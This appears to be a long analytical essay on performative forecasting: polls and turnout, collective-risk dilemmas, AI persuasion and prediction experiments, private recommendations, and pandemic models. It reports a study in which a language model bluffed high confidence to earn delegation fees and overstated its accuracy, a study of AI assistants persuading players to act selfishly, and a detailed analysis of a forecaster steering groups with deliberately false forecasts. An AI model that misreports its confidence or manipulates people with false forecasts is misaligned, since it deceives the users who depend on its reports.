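People may also care about being pivotal when they vote. Großer and Schram (2010), in *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, studied 288 students in Amsterdam, divided into 24 electorates of 12. Each electorate had two sides, with three to nine supporters each, and most sessions lasted 100 rounds. Voting cost 1 token. Everyone on the winning side received 4 tokens and everyone on the losing side received 1, whether or not they had voted. In half of the electorates, students saw an accurate poll of the size of each side before deciding whether to vote.

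The polls raised turnout by 22 to 28 per cent, or about 10 percentage points. Turnout was highest when the sides were equal, at 49 per cent where anyone could change sides between rounds and 58 per cent where half the voters always stayed on the same side. It was generally lower when one side was much larger, which is consistent with people voting more when they think their vote might decide the result.

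However, people did not calculate exactly how likely their vote was to change the outcome. Großer and Schram compared their results with a model in which people usually, but not always, choose the better option. The model predicted that polls would have no overall effect on turnout and that the smaller side would vote at a higher rate, but the larger side did.

In electorates where anyone could change sides, people who saw no poll were more likely to vote if they had voted in the previous round or if their choice in that round had been pivotal. Neither had a detectable effect when people saw a poll, so they seem to have relied on the poll instead of their past experience.

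Higher turnout did not always benefit the group. When six people support each side, the rewards total 30 tokens whichever side wins, so each vote reduces total welfare by 1 token. At 58 per cent turnout, the electorate spends about 7 tokens deciding who gets the larger rewards. Großer and Schram found that when the sides were equal, welfare was lower with a poll than without one. Across all electorates, polls hardly changed total welfare, but majorities usually gained while minorities lost or were unaffected.

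Klor and Winter (2007), in *The welfare effects of public opinion polls*, also found that the benefits of polls depend on how the electorate is divided. When the sides were close but unequal, polls raised turnout on the larger side relative to the smaller one, and the larger side won more often. In lopsided electorates, polls reduced the minority's relative payoff but increased total welfare.

These polls reported people's preferences, not how many would vote, so high turnout did not make them right or wrong. The results show that public information can change participation, but not whether people would fulfil a forecast of turnout.

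### AI advisers in a collective-risk game

A forecaster that talks to each member could try to persuade them as well as inform them. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues tested AI persuasion on 1,283 people playing a version of the collective-risk dilemma (*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, 2026). Groups normally had five members and played five rounds. In each round, every player had 10 tokens, and the group needed to contribute an average of 6 per player. If it fell short, everyone had an 80 per cent chance of losing their remaining tokens.

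Players in the control groups chose once per round. Players in the other groups made an initial choice, then read a fixed message or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. Some assistants encouraged larger contributions and others smaller ones. Half of the AI groups had a personalised assistant, which adapted its arguments to how each player had divided money between themselves and others in an earlier test.

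| Condition | Average contribution | Successful rounds out of five | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed cooperative message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants helped mainly in the first round, and their effect then faded even though people kept talking to them. The selfish assistants had a larger effect that lasted throughout the game. Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation.

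Part of this asymmetry may come from the design. The selfish assistants usually suggested giving 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative ones usually suggested giving only 1 more. The control groups already succeeded in three quarters of rounds, which left limited room for improvement. They also gave on average only 0.3 tokens per person more than they needed, so even a small reduction could make a group fail. In the selfish conditions, average contributions fell by less than 1 token, but successful rounds fell by about a third without personalisation and by nearly half with it.

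Some players who talked to a selfish assistant reasoned like members who hear an overly optimistic forecast. One noted that the group had reached 31 points when that player gave 8, and concluded that giving 7 might still leave it at 30, the minimum. The group still reaches the minimum if only one player reasons this way, but it falls short if two players each give one token less.

The assistants argued for a choice and did not forecast what the other players would do, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust AI forecasts. Møller and colleagues note that several earlier studies found little or no effect of AI on cooperation. They suggest this may be because many of the assistants in those studies supplied information instead of trying to persuade. If so, a forecaster that only gives numbers may have less influence than these assistants did.

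### People who act as an AI predicted

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied what happens when people believe an AI has predicted their own behaviour. They based their experiments on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI has predicted the person will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted they will take both. People choose without knowing the prediction. Because the experimenters have already fixed it, taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

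In one study, 41 per cent of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel determined the contents. In a larger study of 601 people, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent with an AI and 15 per cent with a random process. The supposed AI did not predict anything, but people in the larger study estimated its accuracy at about 62 per cent before seeing whether it had been right.

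Naito and Shirado suggest that people treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Someone who reasons this way would expect Box B to be full if they took it alone and empty if they took both. But on this reasoning, taking only Box B is worth more on average only if the AI's accuracy is above two thirds. At 62 per cent, it would be worth $1.86, compared with $2.14 for taking both. Some individuals may have trusted the AI more than that, but people who took one box did not rate its accuracy significantly higher than people who took both did, so their reasoning remains partly unexplained.

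Naito and Shirado also asked 201 people to make the choice five times and told them after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted one box for some people and both boxes for the rest. The predictions' overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent although the predictions never changed, which they compare to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The rise in correct predictions came from people whom the AI always predicted would take both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so taking it alone paid nothing and taking both paid $1. Many could have learned to take both from the payoffs, without trusting the AI. When the AI always predicted one box, the share of people who took only one did not rise. The predictions came true more often because they determined the payoffs, unlike a forecast in the collective-risk dilemma.

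People's trust did not follow the AI's record either. The AI's accuracy improved over the five rounds, but people's estimates of it averaged 57.6 per cent and showed no clear trend. The Bayesian rule of Góis and colleagues does not describe such people well.

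## When steering helps a group and when it harms it

Steering helps a group if its members earn more in total than they would have without a forecaster. Comparing their earnings with what they would have earned if everyone defected can overstate the forecaster's benefit, because some groups cooperate without one.

### What the group would do without a forecaster

Without a forecaster, members rely on their own expectations. If everyone belongs to one group and expects each other member to cooperate with the same probability, they all cooperate when the chance of being pivotal is above c/r and all defect otherwise. A group that succeeds this way contributes more than it needs to, because every member cooperates.

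Góis and colleagues measure what is at stake by dividing the welfare of the best state by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, a ratio that game theorists call the price of anarchy. In a single group, the best state has exactly m cooperators and the worst equilibrium has none, so the ratio is about

(1 − cT)/(1 − r).

For the earlier group of six, with c = 0.2, T = 0.5 and r = 0.4, this ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, or 540 points against 360. A forecaster can therefore raise welfare by at most 50 per cent if all six would otherwise defect. If all six would otherwise cooperate, they would earn 480 points without a forecaster, and the best forecast could add only 12.5 per cent.

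The ratio grows as the risk rises or the cost falls. But the same changes lower c/r, so members cooperate unaided over a wider range of expectations. A large ratio alone therefore doesn't show that a group needs a forecaster. Whether members cooperate unaided also depends on the size of the group. When c/r is 1/6 and half the members must cooperate, a group of three cooperates unaided if its members' shared expectation is between about 0.09 and 0.91. In a group of 24 or more, no shared expectation is enough, because the chance that exactly the right number of others will cooperate is always below 1/6.

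Depositors in a sound bank like Merton's also have much to gain from a good forecaster. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, show that a prompt alert about impending disasters can eliminate panic. People who know that an alert would come in time can safely wait for it, and they have no reason to run as long as none comes. The result assumes that the losses from waiting build up gradually, so a short delay does little harm.

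### A forecast that destroys cooperation

A trusted forecast can also harm a group that was doing well. Suppose Ines, Tom and Ravi form a group that needs two cooperators, with B = 100, c = 0.1 and r = 0.6. Each expects each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.5, and so has a 0.5 chance of being pivotal. Because this is greater than c/r, which is 1/6, all three cooperate without a forecast, and welfare is 270.

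The forecaster now announces that nobody will cooperate, which lowers each member's chance of being pivotal to 0.5(1 − τ), where τ is their trust in the forecaster. If τ is 2/3 or more, that chance is at most 1/6, and all three defect. Welfare falls to 120, but because the forecast was right, trust rises, for example from 0.7 to 0.9. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to avoid this outcome, and repeated retraining usually leads to it.

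Trust below 2/3 protects the group, but only if enough members share the doubt:

| Members with trust above 2/3 | Cooperators | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 270 |
| One | 2 | 280 |
| Two | 1 | 110 |
| Three | 0 | 120 |

If only one player believes the forecast, the group is not harmed and even avoids an unnecessary contribution. If only one player doubts it, that player cooperates alone and ends with 30 points, while the two believers end with 40 each, so the doubter would have done better to believe the forecast.

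Distrust also keeps useful forecasts from working. The group's best outcome is 280 points, with two cooperators. A forecast that only Ines and Tom will contribute can produce this outcome, but Ravi stops contributing only if his trust is at least 2/3. Trust that high lets the group gain 10 points but also exposes it to a loss of 150. It therefore benefits the group on average only if the chance that the forecaster will announce universal defection is less than 1 in 16.

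### Optimism that invites free-riding

An optimistic forecast can harm the same group even if it starts out accurate. Suppose trust is 0.5 and the forecaster announces that each member will cooperate with probability 0.99. Each member's chance of being pivotal falls to about 0.26, which is still above 1/6, so all three cooperate. Because the forecast succeeded, their trust rises to 0.8. When the forecaster repeats the announcement, each member is more confident that the others will cooperate, so the chance of being pivotal falls to about 0.12 and everyone defects.

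Field experiments on political campaigns have found a similar response. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) followed 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities before and after the climate strike of 20 September 2019. Respondents estimated what share of those surveyed would take part. The researchers then told a random part of the sample what share had said they would probably go (about a quarter), and let everyone revise their estimate. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered the average person's probability of taking part by 0.67 percentage points.

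On average, respondents first expected 25 per cent to take part, but 11 per cent did. If the estimated effect is right, a believable lower forecast would have increased turnout. In Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023), Perino advises organisers not to exaggerate their turnout predictions. Perino also notes that some people dislike large crowds and full trains, so free-riding may not explain the whole effect.

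Two other experiments gave people true information about their peers. In *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told some university students in Hong Kong about others' plans the day before a protest. Students were less likely to go if they expected more people to attend. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* reports that canvassers for a major European party canvassed less when they learned that more of their peers would take part than they had believed. A truthful forecaster can therefore cause free-riding.

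### A wrong model of how members respond

A forecast of high turnout can discourage some people from protesting and encourage others. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2021) recruited likely protesters on Facebook before two right-wing demonstrations in Germany and the left-wing counterprotests against them. Each person saw either a high or a low official forecast of turnout. The high forecast for their own side lowered right-wing participants' intentions to protest by 0.15 standard deviations and raised left-wing participants' intentions by 0.17. In Berlin, photographs people sent from the protest supported the result for the left.

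Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives. The left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement, enjoyed its protests more and could expect more public approval. These effects are small, but a forecaster who found that a high forecast encouraged one movement and then used it on the other would have discouraged that movement's supporters. Knowing a movement's politics isn't enough to predict the response. The climate-strike study found free-riding in a broad sample of adults, whereas the left-wing counterprotesters were already likely to protest.

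*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) points out that people may ignore a recommendation that suits their own preferences once they anticipate how other people will respond to the recommendations those people receive.

Members can also rely too much on a public forecast. Suppose they want to estimate some quantity correctly but care four times as much about matching each other. Each has a private estimate with an average squared error of 1, and the forecaster announces one with an average squared error of 10. If members cared only about accuracy, they would give the forecast a weight of 1/11. But because they also want to match each other and know that everyone has heard the forecast, they give it a weight of 1/3 in equilibrium. The average squared error of their choices is then about 1.56, compared with 1 without the forecast. A forecaster who expected members to discount a rough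 forecast properly would not foresee this increase.

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published this argument in 2002. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) notes that a perfectly accurate announcement is still best in their model, and that Lars Svensson later showed that more precise public information does harm only in very special circumstances. But *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) finds that harm is more likely when people choose how much information of their own to gather, because a public announcement leads them to gather less.

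### Trust spent before it is most needed

A forecaster who steers with false forecasts may have no influence left when the stakes are highest. In the three-person chain, Ines's trust had fallen to 0.21 after five rounds of steering, too low for the forecaster to persuade her again. If everyone's endowment in the sixth round were 1,000 points instead of 100, the forecaster could get no better result than universal defection, which gives 1,500 points. Full cooperation would give 2,100.

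If the forecaster had caused the failure one round earlier, Ines's trust would have been about 0.97 before the important round. The group would have lost 60 points in round 5 and gained 600 in round 6. The forecaster can only time the failure this way if it knows the important round is coming. Otherwise it has to keep some trust in reserve, which means giving up some successes.

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, analyse a similar choice for an agency that warns of recurring disasters, such as the World Health Organization. In their model, the agency's reputation is the public's belief about how accurate its information is. The agency downplays threats when its reputation is low and sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high. It shares all its information only when its reputation is in between. Some false alarms and missed warnings may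 therefore come from an agency managing its reputation rather than from poor information.

The evidence on whether false alarms reduce trust is mixed. A 2009 analysis by the economist Dan Sutter and a colleague, described in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where more of the recent warnings had been false. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and that residents' beliefs about the rate did not match it. Deaths are a more reliable measure than survey answers, but they also depend on the storm and the housing. If people don't keep track of the forecaster's record, a false forecast may reduce trust less than the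 Bayesian rule implies.

### A forecaster with other interests

So far the forecaster has wanted either accuracy or a successful group, but many real forecasters also want something else. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they fear blame if nothing happens. Such a forecaster protects its reputation by staying silent when the group needs a warning. A company may instead recommend too much. *Inflated Recommendations* (2025) shows that a firm can increase its profit by recommending a product even to some customers it suits badly.

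*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) estimates how much a user can lose by trusting an AI agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates to it. The user can do a task alone, for a net payoff of 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to attempt it, whether or not it succeeds. Success is worth 1. The agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 15 per cent on hard ones, so after the fee, delegating is worth an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one. Only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard, and it reports high or low confidence to the user.

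The researchers gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, and told the model its true chance of success on each task. In about 4,000 trials, it reported high confidence on 98 per cent of easy tasks and 56 per cent of hard ones. The table shows how these reports affect the average payoff in one round for a user who believes them. An able agent gets easy tasks 80 per cent of the time, and a weak one 20 per cent.

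| | No agent | Honest reports | Reports as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | about 0.65 |
| Weak agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | about 0.35 |

Arghal and colleagues calculated the losses over two rounds, assuming that in the second round a strategic agent always reports high confidence. Across different mixes of honest, strategic, able and weak agents, a trusting user lost 68 per cent of what honest reports would have added. If all agents are strategic, a trusting user is better off without an agent unless at least 64 per cent of the agents are able.

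A user who knew how often the agent bluffed still suffered 71 per cent of the loss. Such a user can stop delegating, and so never does worse than with no agent, but loses information because they cannot tell which of the confident reports are true. Distrust doesn't give a lone doubter in a group game the same protection, because the believers' choices can make the group fail.

These figures come from one model that the researchers had told to be strategic, and a formula stood in for the user. The result also depended on the wording of the request, and the loss reached 85 per cent with other wordings. But the model also bluffed on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when the researchers simply asked, and by 19.2 points when it had a fee to gain. The model was reporting on its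 own ability, not predicting what other people would do, but any forecaster who earns more when people respond has the same incentive to bluff.

### Who bears the cost

A forecaster who names the cooperators also decides who bears the cost of cooperating. When a group of three needs two cooperators and gets exactly two, the third member free-rides. With B = 100, c = 0.1 and r = 0.6, they end with 90, 90 and 100 points. If the group would otherwise have failed, everyone gains, since each would have had 40. If all three would have cooperated anyway, only the free-rider gains from the forecast.

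In a network, steering can leave a player worse off than having no forecaster. In the chain, where c is 0.3 and r is 0.5, Ines defects without a forecaster and has 100 points, while Tom and Ravi have 20 each. When the forecaster uses a false forecast to get everyone to cooperate, each has 70. Welfare rises, but Ines loses 30 points.

Whether that is acceptable depends on more than the total. Góis and colleagues cite two views set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. The first is that people should judge a forecasting model partly by its consequences, which builds moral choices into the model. The second is that the forecaster should account for its own influence and aim for a stable, accurate forecast. Góis and colleagues reply that aiming for such a forecast may also reflect moral values, and that it does harm in their setting.

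Unequal shares add up if the forecaster names the same people every time. Over 30 rounds in the single group, Ines and Tom would each earn 2,700 points and Ravi 3,000. If the three took turns free-riding, each would earn 2,800. Under the Bayesian rule, taking turns makes no difference to trust. When members' own expectation is 0.5, each correct forecast made with certainty quadruples everyone's odds that the forecaster is reliable, whoever contributes. Members who also revised their own expectations would soon learn a fixed pattern, and Ines and Tom would then keep cooperating without a forecaster.

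Real people may object to such an arrangement. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gurdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated-equilibrium recommendations*, studied two-person games in which following recommendations gave both players the same payoff on average but unequal payoffs each time. Players were less willing to follow the recommendations when the payoffs were more unequal, even though each had an equal chance of getting the larger one. People who always get the smaller payoff would probably be even less willing.

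How much unfairness members will accept depends on what they would lose by refusing. If Ines refuses in the single group, the group fails and she drops from 90 points to 40. Refusing would make sense to her only if she counted each point by which she trails Ravi as a loss of more than five points. With c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, she would trail Ravi by 30 points and refusing would drop her only from 70 to 50, so it would make sense if she counted each point of that gap as a loss of more than two thirds of a point. Taking turns therefore matters most when members give up nearly as much by cooperating as they save.

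### Conditions for raising welfare

Steering is likely to raise welfare if:

- The group would otherwise fail, or would pay for more cooperators than it needs. If exactly the required number would cooperate anyway, a forecaster can't improve on that and might upset it.
- The forecaster knows how these particular members respond to a high forecast, because the same announcement brings some people out and keeps others at home.
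- Enough trust remains for the rounds with the most at stake, since a forecaster whom nobody believes can't prevent the largest losses.
- The forecaster gains when the group succeeds. One that gains from being right, or from being followed, can do just as well out of a failure.
- The members who pay also end up better off than they would have been without the forecaster, or take turns at paying. Otherwise they have good reason to stop following its forecasts.

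## Coordinating a group without false forecasts

A forecaster who wants a group to succeed can choose among several forecasts that would each come true if announced, announce one that will not come true, or recommend actions without forecasting. In the earlier example where Ines, Tom and Ravi form a single group that needs two cooperators and c/r is 0.6, a fully trusted forecaster can accurately announce either no cooperators or two. Announcing two raises welfare by 90 points.

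The three-person chain offers no such choice, because the only yes-or-no forecast that comes true there is that everyone will defect. Góis and colleagues write that deliberately announcing a wrong forecast is not an ethical option, although the plan they derive for the chain uses wrong forecasts in most rounds. Recommendations avoid the problem because advice to cooperate does not predict what anyone will do. It implies only that each member will do well to follow their advice if the others follow theirs.

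### Private recommendations

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea now called correlated equilibrium. The forecaster picks a plan for the whole group at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each member only their own part. These probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no member can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

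Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies: Back to the roots*, retell one of Aumann's examples. If two players both cooperate, each gets 6 points. If only one does, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector 7, and if both defect, they get nothing. The forecaster picks "both cooperate", "only the first cooperates" or "only the second cooperates" with equal probability, and tells each player only their own action. A player told to cooperate knows the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so expects 4 points from obeying and 3.5 from defecting. A player told to defect knows the other will cooperate, and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6. The game also has a third action, which the forecaster never recommends and which would pay less than obeying. Each player earns 5 points on average, compared with about 4.67 in the best Nash equilibrium.

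In the chain, where c/r is 0.6, the forecaster can use these probabilities:

| Who receives advice to cooperate | Share of rounds | Successful groups | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3 | 3 | 210 |
| Ines and Tom | 1/4 | 2 | 190 |
| Ines and Ravi | 1/4 | 2 | 190 |
| Nobody | 1/6 | 0 | 150 |
| Average | | 2 | 190 |

Ines receives advice to cooperate in five sixths of the rounds. In 60 per cent of those rounds, exactly one of the other two cooperates, so her chance of being pivotal is 0.6. This equals c/r, so she does as well by obeying as by disobeying. When she is told to defect, nobody else cooperates, so she would waste 30 points by cooperating.

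Tom's group needs only Tom and Ines. When he receives advice to cooperate, he knows that Ines will too, so he gains 20 points by obeying. When the advice is to defect, Ines cooperates with probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/6) = 0.6, and he again loses nothing by obeying. The same is true of Ravi.

A cautious forecaster can break these ties by giving members a small gain from obeying. If it recommends full cooperation in 32 per cent of rounds, full defection in 18 per cent, and each of the other two plans in 25 per cent, every member strictly prefers to obey. The average number of successful groups falls only from 2 to 1.96.

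The scheme needs the rounds in which everyone defects, even though they look wasteful. Ines follows advice to cooperate only if it often means that just one of the others is cooperating, so some rounds have to leave out Tom or Ravi. The one left out would prefer to cooperate in those rounds, because Ines is cooperating, so he follows advice to defect only if it often means that Ines is defecting too. No other correlated equilibrium in this chain gives a higher average number of successful groups or higher average welfare.

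The six rounds of false forecasts in the earlier table produced the same averages, two successful groups and 190 points. Over a longer period, false forecasts could do slightly better, but welfare would stay below 202.5 points per round. Private recommendations don't require a cycle of losing and regaining trust, or depend on members failing to notice a pattern, since members know the probabilities from the start.

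### Why a public forecast cannot replace them

As in the earlier table for the chain, publicly forecasting that everyone will cooperate would make Ines defect, and forecasting that only Ines and Tom will cooperate would make Ravi cooperate too. Góis and colleagues point out that Tom and Ravi hear the same public forecast about Ines, so if they trust it equally, they act alike. But the scheme above requires them to act differently in half of the rounds.

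Announcing a separate probability for each member doesn't solve this, because it leaves out how their choices are linked. When Ines receives advice to cooperate, Tom and Ravi each cooperate 70 per cent of the time. If they chose independently, exactly one of them would cooperate only 42 per cent of the time, which is too seldom to persuade her. The shared random plan links their choices and raises this to 60 per cent.

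Some public forecasts of probabilities match a Nash equilibrium in the chain. The best of them gives Ines a 0.6 chance of cooperating, Tom a chance of 1 and Ravi a chance of 0.4. But this forecast makes all three indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it is accurate only if they happen to choose with those probabilities. Even then, average welfare is only 170 points.

Forges and Ray also describe a variant, due to Moulin and Vial, in which players decide whether to commit to the forecaster's plan before they hear any advice. In one of their examples, both players earn 4 points by committing, instead of the 3 they earn in the game's only Nash equilibrium. Committing in advance doesn't help in the collective-risk dilemma, where each member has only two actions. A member who refuses to commit and always defects behaves differently from an obedient member only in rounds where the advice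 is to cooperate, so refusing benefits the member exactly when disobeying that advice would.

To make private recommendations, the forecaster needs a separate channel to each member, and members must not tell each other what they were advised. If Tom and Ravi both told Ines that they had been advised to cooperate, she would defect. Members also have to believe that the forecaster uses the announced probabilities. They can check this over time. Ines, for example, should see both of the others cooperate in 40 per cent of the rounds in which she is advised to cooperate. Forges and Ray report that a vast majority of people in recent experiments followed such recommendations, although people followed them less often in the Chicken experiment described earlier.

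### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster can also say what will happen under some condition without saying whether the condition will hold. For example, it might tell a group of ten, "If six of you join, a seventh is not needed." The statement is true whatever the members do, but members who already know that the group needs six cooperators learn nothing new from it.

Suppose instead that the members wrongly believe that all ten have to cooperate, that c/r is 0.2, and that each expects each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.6. A member then thinks the chance of being pivotal is 0.6⁹, or about 1 per cent, and defects. After hearing the conditional forecast, the member knows that their choice matters only if exactly five of the other nine cooperate. The chance of this is about 25 per cent, so the member cooperates.

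The same true statement can also stop people from cooperating. If members expect each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.9, learning that six cooperators are enough reduces each member's chance of being pivotal from 39 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The conditional forecast corrects a mistaken belief about how many cooperators the group needs, but that belief may have been the reason people cooperated.

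Conditional forecasts work better if someone outside the predicted group controls the condition. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. A single forecast above 70 per cent leads to extra care and turns out too high, while a forecast of 70 per cent or less leads to no extra care and turns out too low. A forecaster maximizing its accuracy score would announce exactly 70 per cent, and these patients would not get the extra care they need.

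Two honest conditional forecasts, a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it, would make the right decision obvious. But as in the earlier choice between two actions, a lone forecaster scored on the result would have a reason to lie. The outcome is easier to predict without extra care, so the forecaster could discourage it by claiming that it would raise the risk above 90 per cent. Hudson again proposes competition between forecasters as the remedy.

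### Several scenarios at once

If a forecaster knows that any of several forecasts would come true, it could announce all of them. In the single group, it could truthfully say that nobody will cooperate if everyone expects nobody to, and that Ines and Tom will cooperate if everyone expects them to. This gives the members more information than either forecast alone, but it doesn't tell them which outcome to expect.

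If Ines considers the two scenarios equally likely, her chance of being pivotal is 0.5. This is below the 0.6 she needs to cooperate, so she defects, and Tom does the same for the same reason. The group fails, although it would have succeeded if the forecast had named only the good outcome. Adding the other two pairs of cooperators to the list for fairness doesn't help. If the members consider all four scenarios equally likely, each member's chance of being pivotal is still 0.5, so nobody cooperates.

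Góis and colleagues consider publishing snapshots of what people would do before they hear a forecast. They warn that people may mistake a snapshot for a forecast of what will happen afterwards, and that the number of snapshots can arbitrarily affect the result. For example, the earlier group of ten, which needs five cooperators, went from four cooperators to six and then to none. Such a group succeeds if it acts after one snapshot but fails if it acts after two.

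### Disclosing the purpose

*Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) describes how a scientist may appear to offer an ordinary prediction while using it to push people towards some action. Ortmann calls this "act obfuscation" and considers it wrong even when the influence leads to a good result. A forecaster can avoid it by disclosing that the forecast is meant to influence its audience.

The forecaster can explain why it named exactly two cooperators in the single group without necessarily weakening the forecast. It can say that it named Ines and Tom because the group needs two cooperators and the forecast will come true if they believe it. Each still has good reason to cooperate if the other does. In the chain, however, a false forecast that Ravi will defect would stop working if the forecaster explained it. Once Ines knew that the forecaster had said this only to persuade her to cooperate,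 she would expect both of the others to cooperate, and she would defect.

Even a self-fulfilling forecast can lose its effect if disclosure makes people trust the forecaster less. Ines needed a trust weight of about 0.41 to follow such a forecast in the single group, so she would stop cooperating if disclosure lowered her trust from 0.5 to 0.4. An announcement may still influence people who see through it, since three people in the Valencia experiment kept cooperating when they could have ruled out computer players. But three people are very few, and nobody had told them the announcement's purpose.

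### The Imperial College pandemic model

Researchers at Imperial College London published an influential set of Covid-19 scenarios on 16 March 2020. Their model, CovidSim, simulated contacts between people at home, school, work and in the wider community. One graph showed that projected demand for critical care beds would far exceed the number available, even with moderate measures. The researchers concluded that suppressing the epidemic was the only viable strategy.

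In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue that the model may have changed the epidemic in three ways. First, it may have led the British government's scientific advisers to give firmer advice. Earlier in the month they had offered ministers a range of options, but two days after discussing the model they said that schools had to close. Second, it clearly affected policy, as the government adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days. Third, it may have led people to reduce their contacts voluntarily, though van Basshuysen and colleagues call this more speculative because people could have been reacting to other news.

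The scenario without strict measures was conditional, describing what would happen if the government did not introduce them. Introducing them therefore did not prove the scenario wrong, although some critics called the model too pessimistic when infections stayed below it. For this reason, Van Basshuysen and colleagues distinguish the scenario from a self-defeating forecast.

The scenarios covered different combinations of policies but still left out how people reacted without waiting for the government. The model's results were also particularly sensitive to its estimate of how well social distancing would work. That depends on what people do, which may in turn depend on the published results.

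Publishing several scenarios also didn't prevent misunderstanding. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that scepticism about the early projections may have contributed to the British government's reluctance to impose the short lockdown its advisers called for in autumn 2020. If so, a conditional forecast can damage trust without being wrong.

### Judging a model by its effects

Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that people should judge such a model partly by what it changed. They compare it to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he quits smoking and drinking and starts exercising more. The warning may help the patient live longer, and nobody would call the doctor incompetent for not predicting exactly how much longer. Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, called this view "appraisal" in 2023.

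Ortmann reports a strong objection by the philosophers Winsberg and Harvard, who hold that influencing people "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Lockdowns do harm as well as good, and reasonable people disagree about how to weigh the two. If scientists publish an unlikely worst case to make people stay at home, they impose their own answer while appearing only to report the science, and citizens and politicians lose the chance to make an informed choice.

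Van Basshuysen and colleagues agree that modellers should not build or choose a model for its effect, a principle they call "no wishful modelling". They would judge a model's effects only afterwards. Ortmann replies that modellers who expect to influence people cannot pretend otherwise, and that ignoring a foreseeable effect can do serious harm. The doctor in the analogy surely warns the patient partly because the warning may change the patient's behaviour. *Austinian model evaluation* goes further than the 2021 paper and argues that influencing people can sometimes be a legitimate purpose of a model, and that people can then judge the model by whether it achieves that purpose.

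Ortmann's reply is persuasive for forecasts to groups. In the single group, a forecaster that refused to consider the effects of its forecast would still have to pick one of the two accurate forecasts, and might pick the one that leads to the worse outcome. But this does not justify false forecasts, and Winsberg and Harvard's objection applies fully to forecasting a worst case that the forecaster doesn't believe.

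Judging models by their effects also makes them hard to evaluate, because if a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can always say that the warning prevented it. Ortmann notes that this defence could protect even a bad model from criticism. A partial answer is to compare what happened with the scenario closest to the policies the government adopted, but it is still hard to separate the effect of those policies from everything else that changed.

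The rival view, which Khosrowi called "mitigation", aims for a forecast that remains accurate after people react. Van Basshuysen and colleagues recommend including the public's reaction in the model as a less troubling way to deal with its influence. Suppose a city would have 1,000 infections a day if people did not change their behaviour, and each infection in the published forecast prevents half an infection. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 500 infections. An accurate forecast has to solve

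ŷ = 1,000 − 0.5ŷ,

which gives about 667.

This forecast is right, but it leaves the city with 167 more infections a day than the wrong forecast of 1,000 would have. The forecaster could instead say that there will be 1,000 infections a day unless people change their behaviour. That is true, and if people respond as strongly as to an unconditional forecast, infections fall to 500. If the condition reassures them and they respond only half as strongly, infections fall to 750, which is more than after the accurate forecast.

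Supporters of mitigation can answer that a city needs reliable numbers to plan hospital beds, and that elected politicians, not modellers, should decide how many infections to accept. An accurate model of the public's reaction helps politicians decide, because it shows what each announcement would cause. However, van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that these reactions are poorly understood and can change, for example when people tire of social distancing.

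A more fundamental objection is that accuracy may not determine which forecast to announce. In the single group, a model that correctly includes the members' reactions yields both the good forecast and the bad one. In the chain, the only accurate yes-or-no forecast it yields is the bad one. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* makes the related point that predictions used to allocate help are meant to support decisions as well as to be accurate.

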